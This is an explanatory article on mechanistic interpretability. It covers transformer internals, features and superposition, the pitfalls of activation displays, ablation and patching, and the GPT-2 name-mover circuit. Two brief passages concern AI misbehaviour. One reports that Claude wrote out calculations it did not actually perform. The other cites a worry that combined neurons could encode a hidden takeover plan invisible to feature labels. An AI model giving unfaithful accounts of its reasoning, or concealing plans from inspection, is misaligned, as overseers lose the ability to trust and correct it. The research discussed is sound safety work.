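# Circuit-level explanations of language model outputs, and what "pathways lighting up" means

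## What happens inside a transformer, and four meanings of "lighting up"

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Most current ones, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called parameters, until the predictions are good, but it leaves no record of what any one number is for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms that give a network its capabilities. A circuit-level explanation identifies the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that produced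 a given output, and describes what each part did.

Accounts of this work often describe part of a model as "lighting up". In March 2025 TIME compared a new Anthropic tool to brain imaging, in which scientists watch which parts light up as a person thinks about different things. IBM, in *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, described the same research as isolating key pathways, or "circuits", that "light up when Claude responds to specific prompts". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also uses the phrase throughout, for a set of internal patterns that are each linked to one word. When such a pattern lights up, according to Anthropic, the word is "on its mind", though the model is not necessarily saying it. Two months later The Indian Express, in *AI ‘thinking’ words it never says* (2026), repeated the passage almost unchanged, except that the word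 was now "represented in its internal processing". Both versions report the same observation, and "lights up" fits whether it is described as a thought, as in Anthropic's version, or as a computation, as in the newspaper's.

### One prompt on its way through the model

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", GPT-2 XL, a small early OpenAI model, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has five tokens, one for each word. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of 1,600 numbers, then adds another list that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position.

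GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each reads from the residual stream and adds something to it without overwriting what is there. The vector at "is" after the last layer is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the 48 layers added at that position. Many methods for dividing an output among the parts of a model rely on this fact.

Each layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads (25 per layer in GPT-2 XL), which move information from one position to another. A head at the position of "is" has two jobs:

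- It settles where to read. From the vector at "is" the head computes a query, and from the vector at each position up to that point it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position receives, and the weights add up to one.
- It settles what to copy. From each position the head also computes a value vector. It averages these using the weights, transforms the average once more, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is".

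One set of parameters in an attention head determines how much it reads from each word, and another determines what it copies. A head might put 0.8 of its weight on "France", but a researcher who knows this does not yet know what the head copies from that word. It could be the identity of the country, or only the fact that the word is a proper noun.

The second half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" to mean the hidden units of these MLP layers, the usual meaning in language models. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer and 307,200 in all. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights and adds up the products. It then passes the total through a function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings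 most negative ones close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation and adds it to the residual stream.

So a neuron's input side and output side can look quite different. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron pushes the output towards "John" in two unrelated cases: the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron also does this with negative activations, which add its output vector in reverse. This is possible because newer models multiply together two readings of the residual stream, whereas GPT-2 XL takes only one. Someone who looked only for large positive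 activations would miss this effect.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at "is" and compares it with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 XL). Each comparison gives a logit, the score for that token. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit for "Lyon", "Paris" is about 20 times as likely. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

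### A complete record that explains nothing yet

A researcher with access to the model can save every number in this process. Neuroscientists can't do this with a living brain, because scans give only a very fuzzy picture of individual neurons, as TIME noted. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. Even the five-token prompt above produces about 1.5 million neuron activations in GPT-2 XL, not counting the attention weights or the residual stream.

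None of these numbers has a label. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens the full set of parameters and activations to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but says this still does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes activations as rich in information but opaque to a human reader. Suppose that neuron 1,305 in layer 30 has an activation of 4.2 at "France". The record does not show what the neuron responds to in general, whether 4.2 is high for that neuron, or whether the answer would have been different without it. Bau divides the open problems into what information a pattern of activity holds and what the network uses that information for.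 The second is much harder to determine from recorded activations.

TIME wrote that the new tool showed "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. That is fair for neurons, but features and circuits are the researchers' reconstruction. The same article quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its method captures only a fraction of the total computation on short, simple prompts.

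### Features and superposition

To make sense of the record, researchers look for better units than single numbers. The most common is the feature, which is a direction in the model's activity, or a learned unit, that stands for one recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, one of millions of such features in that model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the idea as a sum. If two features are active with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their directions are *W*₁ and *W*₂, the activity vector is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. They acknowledge that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give, and roughly define it as a property of the input to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own.

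Real networks don't have enough neurons to give each concept its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, along directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but stored more than two when each feature was usually absent.

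A two-dimensional example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours each show a false reading of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, so the same filter removes both. The second feature, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62 and is left at 0.31. The scheme works as long as such overlaps are rare. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions that barely overlap, and the interference is far milder than in this example.

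The toy networks show that superposition can happen. Researchers still disagree about how much of it there is in large language models. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons can be understood as they are.

Researchers train two kinds of extra network alongside a model to turn its activity into features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a few active features from a large dictionary. For example, it might turn the 1,600 numbers at "France" into forty features, each with a strength, from a dictionary of many thousands. Multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results gives approximately the original numbers. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. Researchers can substitute it for the layer and follow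 the effect of one feature on another across that step. In both cases the features belong to the extra network, so researchers need to test how closely they match the workings of the original model.

### Circuits and pathways

A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour of the model. When Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the term to the study of image-recognition networks in 2020, they meant features joined by weights. For example, a curve detector might connect to a dog-head detector through strong positive weights. Every part had a meaning, and researchers could read the connections directly from the network's parameters.

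In work on language models, researchers use "circuit" more loosely, for any subgraph of a model's components, which may be whole attention heads or entire MLP layers. A well-known example consists of two attention heads in sequence. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, so a text containing "Mrs Dursley" makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This is a circuit in the looser sense, though neither head stands for a concept. The looser sense is convenient, but researchers who report finding a circuit may not have explained what each part represents.

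A pathway is one chain of connected parts within a circuit, leading from the input to the output. For "The capital of France is", a hypothetical circuit might have one pathway that starts at "France" and another that starts at "capital", both ending at the logit for "Paris". Researchers often draw such chains in an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and the estimated effects between them. Anthropic used "the pathway" more broadly when it announced the research that TIME and IBM covered. It meant the whole route from the words that go into Claude to the words that come out, with circuits revealing parts of that route. IBM used "pathway" and "circuit" as synonyms.

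### Four claims

Suppose, then, that someone reports that a "France" feature lit up when the model answered "Paris". The report could mean any of four things.

1. The feature is active. Its activation on this prompt is above zero, or above its usual level, and a recording of the run is enough to check this.
2. The feature contributes to the output, by some accounting. For the direct effect of a single part on a logit the accounting is short: leaving the final rescaling aside, multiply the part's activation by the match between its output vector and the output vector for "Paris". Effects that pass through later layers need more elaborate rules, and different rules can give different shares.
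3. Changing the feature changes the output. The researcher sets its activation to another value, runs the rest of the model and compares the logits.
4. The feature is a step in the model's reasoning. It carries an intermediate result, in this case that the country is France, and later parts use it as that result to arrive at the answer.

None of these meanings follows from the one before it without further evidence. For example, a pattern's activity alone doesn't show that it affects the output. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", the pattern for "Soccer" was at the top of their readout. They called this "just a correlation", since the pattern might have caused the answer or might have reflected a decision made elsewhere in the network. So they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally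 strong "Rugby" pattern, and the answer became rugby. Unlike the readout alone, this result supports the claim that changing the pattern changes the output.

The results of interventions can also be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases of "self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. An unchanged output is therefore only weak evidence that the part was idle in the normal run. A changed output doesn't prove that the part was a step in the reasoning either, because the intervention may have damaged something the model needs to answer any question.

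The word "reasoning" is ambiguous because it is also the usual name for the text many models write before they answer. That text can differ from the computation inside the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude sometimes wrote out a calculation even for questions easy enough to answer almost instantly, and Josh Batson of Anthropic said that the company's tools found no evidence that the calculation had taken place. A model's written reasoning therefore cannot establish that a feature was a step in its internal reasoning. Researchers need evidence from the feature's activity and from what happens when they change it.

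## Activation: what is measured and what its size means

It is easy to check whether a feature is active, but harder to interpret the size of its activation. A unit with an activation of 10 often matters no more than one with an activation of 1.

### From weights to a number

In symbols, a neuron in GPT-2 XL computes its activation *a* as

*a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the vector that the neuron reads at one token position, *w* is its list of input weights, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, *b* is a constant, and *f* is a function that brings most negative totals close to zero. Suppose a model kept only three numbers at each position, with *x* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = 0. The total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the activation is about 2.48. Reversing every sign in *x* would make the total −2.5 and the activation about −0.02.

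Newer models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, use gated neurons. Each gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through *f* to act as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum. When the gate is open, that other sum can be positive or negative, and researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles.

A sparse feature has a simpler rule with a hard threshold. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features each take a weighted sum *z* of the residual stream and compare it with a threshold *θ*:

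*a* = *z* if *z* is greater than *θ*, and 0 otherwise

With the numbers above, *z* is 2.5, so a feature's activation is 2.5 if its threshold is 2 and exactly zero if its threshold is 3. Most features have an activation of zero. The largest set that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, but only on the order of a hundred are active at a token position in such models.

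"Active" therefore has a precise meaning for a sparse feature but not for a neuron. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off above which they call it active, and a different cut-off would give a different list of active neurons.

### From a number to a picture

Readers usually see activations as shading on the words of a passage rather than as numbers. The depth of the shading is the unit's activation at that word divided by the highest activation the researchers have recorded for that unit. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3 and a recorded maximum of 4, and another has an activation of 30 and a recorded maximum of 300. The display shades the first at three quarters of full strength and the second at a tenth, although the second activation is ten times as large. The shading shows how unusual the activation is for that unit, so two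 words shaded equally dark for different units may have nothing else in common.

The maximum also depends on which texts the researchers ran, so a fully shaded word marks only the strongest activation found so far. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write passages designed to activate particular neurons in a Qwen model, and the passages produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

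To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest activations. A person, or more often now another language model, looks for what the passages share and writes a short label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Some labels describe the unit's effect instead. Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" for features that make the token X more likely to come next. A feature for the word "during" could be active where the word has just appeared, and a "say during" feature where it is about to appear.

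### Why raw sizes cannot be compared

A toy network with one output, *y*, and three units shows the problem with ranking units by activation:

*y* = 0.1A + 4B + D

On one input, A = 10 and B = 1. B suppresses the unit D, whose activation is max(0, 3 − 4B). Here 3 − 4B is −1, so D is 0, and the output is 5. If the activations were shown on a shared colour scale, A would be by far the brightest, followed by B and then D.

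Now suppose an engineer divides A's activation by 20 on every input and multiplies its output weight by 20 to compensate.

| Unit | Activation before | Output weight before | Activation after | Output weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is still 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 + 0 = 5, and it will match the original network's output on any other input too. But B now ranks above A, so the order of their activations reflects the choice of units rather than what either network does. It is like ranking two distances by their numbers when one is in metres and the other in miles.

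The same rescaling works in real models. In a gated neuron, an engineer can divide the weights of the sum that doesn't go through the gate by 20 and multiply the output vector by 20. Using −20 instead would also swap the positive and negative poles, so even the sign of an activation is partly a convention. For a sparse feature, the engineer divides both the input weights and the threshold. GPT-2 XL's neurons can't be rescaled exactly, because the curve of *f* bends at a fixed place, but nothing in training puts different neurons on a common scale.

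Comparisons within a single unit are the same in both versions of the network. If A is 10 on one prompt and 5 on another, it is half as active on the second prompt in either version. This is a good reason to scale the colours to each unit's own maximum, provided nobody compares the colours of different units.

### Correcting for the output vector

The usual remedy is to multiply the activation by the length of the unit's output vector, which gives the length of the vector the unit adds to the residual stream. For A, which has a single output weight, the product is 10 × 0.1 = 1 before the engineer's change and 0.5 × 2 = 1 after it, so the change doesn't affect this measure.

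Ameisen and colleagues build this correction into training. They train their transcoders with a penalty for each active feature, which keeps the number of active features small. The penalty depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's output vectors. If it depended on the activation alone, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every output vector, without making the features any sparser. The penalty also levels off for large products, so it is only slightly larger for a very strong feature than for a moderately strong one.

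The correction doesn't account for direction. Suppose a unit with activation 2 has the output vector (3, 4), which has length 5, so its corrected size is 2 × 5 = 10. A later neuron with input weights (4, −3) receives 2 × (12 − 12) = 0 from it, while one with input weights (3, 4) receives 2 × (9 + 16) = 50. If every later part were like the first neuron, the unit would have no effect despite its large corrected size. Two units with large corrected sizes can also cancel each other out by writing opposite vectors.

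### The size of everything else

The effect of a vector of a given length also depends on what is already in the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream, the stream's length (its norm) tends to grow. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly a factor of eight over 48 layers.

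Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it by rescaling the vector to a standard size. Doubling every number in the stream would therefore change almost nothing in what the layer reads. A unit's influence depends on how large its vector is relative to the stream. A vector of length 10 is a noticeable part of a stream of length 50, but a very small part of a stream of length 400. Because the stream grows longer from layer to layer, a late neuron has to write a longer vector than an early one to have the same influence on the next layer. A ranking by activation, or even by corrected size, will therefore tend to favour late layers. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the stream may grow because it is easier to outweigh old information with larger new vectors than to erase it.

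Some of the largest activations in a model carry almost no information about the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found a handful of values in the residual stream that could be 100,000 times as large as others. Each is the value of a single coordinate of the stream, not the activation of a neuron or feature. These values appeared in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token, and were nearly the same whatever the text was about. Setting them to zero made the model's predictions collapse, but setting them to their average barely changed the predictions, so the model relies on them as constants. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen et al., 2025) studied a wider range of models and found that suppressing some massive activations did little harm.

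Comparing an entry's value with its usual value at the same kind of token is more useful than scaling it to its maximum, because an entry that is always near its maximum would always look bright when scaled that way. Only experiments can show how well the size of an activation predicts the effect of removing the unit.

### What a firing stands for

Even when a unit is unusually active for that unit, its label may be wrong for the case at hand, because labels come from the strongest examples and most activations are weaker. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret as their activations rise. Cammarata describes a neuron that is strongly active on the Titanic but weakly active on stories of other voyages, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata also describes a Trump neuron that is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with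 Trump. So if a display shows the "Titanic neuron" faintly lit, the text may be about another ship.

The tool that writes the label can also miss why a neuron is active. Cammarata's tool, which looked only at the text before each activation, found "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often active because the word "boat" was about to come next.

An older problem is the choice of texts. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text shared a clear theme, but the top sentences from another collection shared a different, equally clear one. Each collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so a clear theme can reflect the collection as much as the neuron. Shone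 and Dunlap count this finding among the reasons many researchers gave up on neurons. Labels for learned features need the same caution, whether they are concrete, such as "ships", or abstract, such as "reasoning".

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks whose parameters are still random. Their title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Searching millions of features for one that fits the prompt carries a similar risk. Méloux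 and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

A feature can also be narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. Anthropic researchers looked for a "say during" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku across twelve prompts and found no single feature that covered all of them. When a concept is divided among several narrow features, all of them may be only weakly active on a given prompt, so the model may be preparing to write "during" even if no "during" feature is strongly active.

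### The dispute over single neurons

These difficulties would be smaller if each neuron responded to only one thing, but most researchers had assumed that neurons don't. Some neurons are active on several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and the standard explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, which researchers observe. A network with plenty of neurons might still spread each concept over several of them because the directions that represent its concepts don't line up with single neurons.

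Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the standard explanation in October 2026. Cammarata had helped establish it as a co-author of the 2020 work on circuits in image networks. The best-known example from that work was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Several of the predictions this makes about other images hold. The neuron is also active on fox faces and the corners of pool tables but, as the Hindustan Times reported, not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

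The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to a different cause, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to related ones as well. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

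Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because superposition is supposed to result from having too few neurons, and the number of neurons here stayed the same. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories instead of combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

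The evidence from language models is less complete. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by its most generous measure. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

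These percentages don't measure a change in the models. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the work important but overhyped, and warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model, but the tools and the standard for success changed between them. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and what one counts as "one thing".

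Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, centred an objection to Cammarata on that last point. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". In Nanda's view, the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic. An example that the newsletter Hyperdimensional invented to explain Cammarata's idea also shows the risk of a loose definition. An imaginary neuron is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. A clever enough observer can find something in common among the items in almost any list, so a shared property found afterwards proves little unless it also predicts what else will activate the neuron.

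The V-shape neuron passes part of that test, but the new description did not fully replace the old one. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata partly rejects the question of how many meanings a neuron has. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata describes neurons as "control flow" and thinks it more useful to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

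Other critics doubted that the essay had shown much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' internal workings that researchers understand at below 0.01%.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, by Tigges and colleagues, appeared in November and tested the idea more rigorously. The researchers gave a judge model only a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text usually has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations predicted token by token from its description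 alone, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions, which a short description covers. This is a more modest claim than the essay's title makes.

Two groups outside Goodfire give the neuron view some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that can contribute two unrelated concepts is hard to describe with one label, but this is less of a problem when explaining a single answer, because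 the neuron usually contributes only one of them on a given prompt, and the prompt often shows which. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The number of neurons is a harder problem for Cammarata's hopes than the number of meanings. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the neurons they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. That suggests a researcher could ignore most neurons on any one token. But they tested only one model, a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They also left alone one sub-network that handles every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs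 are not already clean, part 1*, included that sub-network and found that the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

The same study covered 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, which fits Cammarata's picture, but the number needed still rose because they had so many more neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Cammarata expects size to help, since larger models have narrower neurons and each explanation limits what its neighbours could mean. Nanda, as reported by the Hindustan Times, worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects is harmless by itself, but together with a neuron for socks it might be part of a plan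 to take over the world, and accurate labels for both would not reveal the plan.

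## Intervention: changing the activity and watching the output

To find out whether changing a part changes the output, researchers compare a normal run with a run in which they have altered that part. The causal effect of the part is

effect = output in the normal run − output with the part set to another value

The output is usually a logit or the difference between two logits, and a positive effect means the part raised it. A part's effect depends on the replacement value researchers choose, so a reported effect means little without that value.

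### Total and direct effect

The toy network in the previous section had the output *y* = 0.1A + 4B + D, with A = 10, B = 1 and D = max(0, 3 − 4B). Removing a unit here means setting it to zero.

| Change to the network | 0.1A | 4B | D | *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | |
| Remove A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove B and hold D at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
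| Keep B in the sum, but compute D as if B were 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | −3 |

A supplies 1 of the output's 5 and B supplies 4, yet removing either one lowers the output by only 1. B normally suppresses D, so when B is removed, D switches on and adds 3, replacing most of the 4 that was lost. Removing B lowers the output by the full 4 only if the researcher also holds D at 0.

B's total effect is 1, the change in the output when every later part can change too. Its direct effect is 4, the change when the other parts keep their normal values. The last row isolates the route through D, which accounts for the remaining −3. The numbers add up exactly because this network sums its units, but in a transformer they add up only approximately.

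The total effect shows how the network would have done without B, while the direct effect shows what B itself added to this output. A part can have a large total effect and no direct effect. For example, in the prompt "The capital of France is", a feature at "France" can't write directly to the logits at "is", because only an attention head can carry its information to that position.

### Choosing the replacement value

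Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over some collection of inputs. If A is 10 on every input to the toy network, zero ablation gives A an effect of 1 and mean ablation gives it an effect of 0. Both results are correct, because A adds 1 to every output but causes no differences between outputs.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average output of earlier parts as a constant. The massive activations described in the previous section are an extreme case of such constants. Mean ablation keeps these constants and removes only what varies from input to input.

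An average can also be a value that the part never takes. A neuron that is 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the rest averages 5. Resample ablation avoids this by using the part's value on another input. If B is 0.9 on that input, D stays off, *y* is 4.6 and the effect is 0.4. If B is 0 there, the effect is 1. Because the effect depends on the input chosen, researchers average over several replacements. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts and still saw large differences between them.

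### Patching in both directions

Activation patching also takes a value from another run, but the researcher picks a second prompt that differs in one respect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a part's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that signal was sufficient to produce the answer in the new setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising, because it restores a bad run. Copying in the other direction is noising, which corrupts a good run. If "Paris" then loses its lead, the original signal was necessary.

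The two directions can give different results for the same part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains this with two simple kinds of logic, one in which the answer requires both of two parts and one in which either part is enough.

| Experiment on one part | The answer needs both parts | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it in a good run | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
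| Restore it in a bad run | The answer stays broken | The answer returns |

A researcher needs to both corrupt good runs and restore bad ones, because corrupting alone will miss parts that have a working substitute, and restoring alone will miss parts that work only in combination.

Patching can only find parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both example prompts ask for a location, so a part that responds to questions about places has much the same activation in both, and copying it changes almost nothing. Patching also takes a separate run for every part tested, so researchers often use a faster approximation based on gradients, which the next section explains.

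### Single routes, and steering

Path patching replaces a part's signal only in the inputs to chosen later parts, so it can test a single connection in a proposed pathway. In the last row of the toy network's table, for example, D is computed as if B were 0 while the output still receives the real B. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to find out which heads influence which others, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a formal way of stating where in a model a behaviour takes place.

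In steering, researchers turn a part up, often far beyond its normal range, and read the text the model then writes. Anthropic did this with the bridge feature to make Golden Gate Claude. Steering shows that a part can push the output in some direction, but not that it did so in any ordinary run. Setting D to 3 in the toy network raises *y* from 5 to 8, yet D contributed nothing to the original 5. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), accordingly separates steering from the methods that diagnose which parts are responsible for a behaviour.

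### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known use of these methods on a language model is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences generated from 15 templates with random names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the examples.

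For replacement values, the researchers used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about who was giving what to whom, but kept the fact that a name belonged in that place. They then worked backwards from the logits with path patching and found three main steps:

- Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and record where.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this to the last word of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
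- Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The researchers checked the copying separately. When they fed names directly through a name mover's copying weights, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They found two heads that lower the correct name's score, so removing them increases its lead. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference.

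When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the copying. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups had matched the model's normal performance about equally well, so matching performance was too weak a test. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit accounts well for the normal run but doesn't include everything the model can fall back on.

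Later work has supported parts of this account and qualified others. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which position the name movers avoid. They found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and patching it made the model give the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right. This is consistent with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found if the 2026 paper requires the correct name to beat every other token. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so their measure misses cases where the model ranks "the" or "her" first.

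### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as the general explanation. They named the behaviour the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

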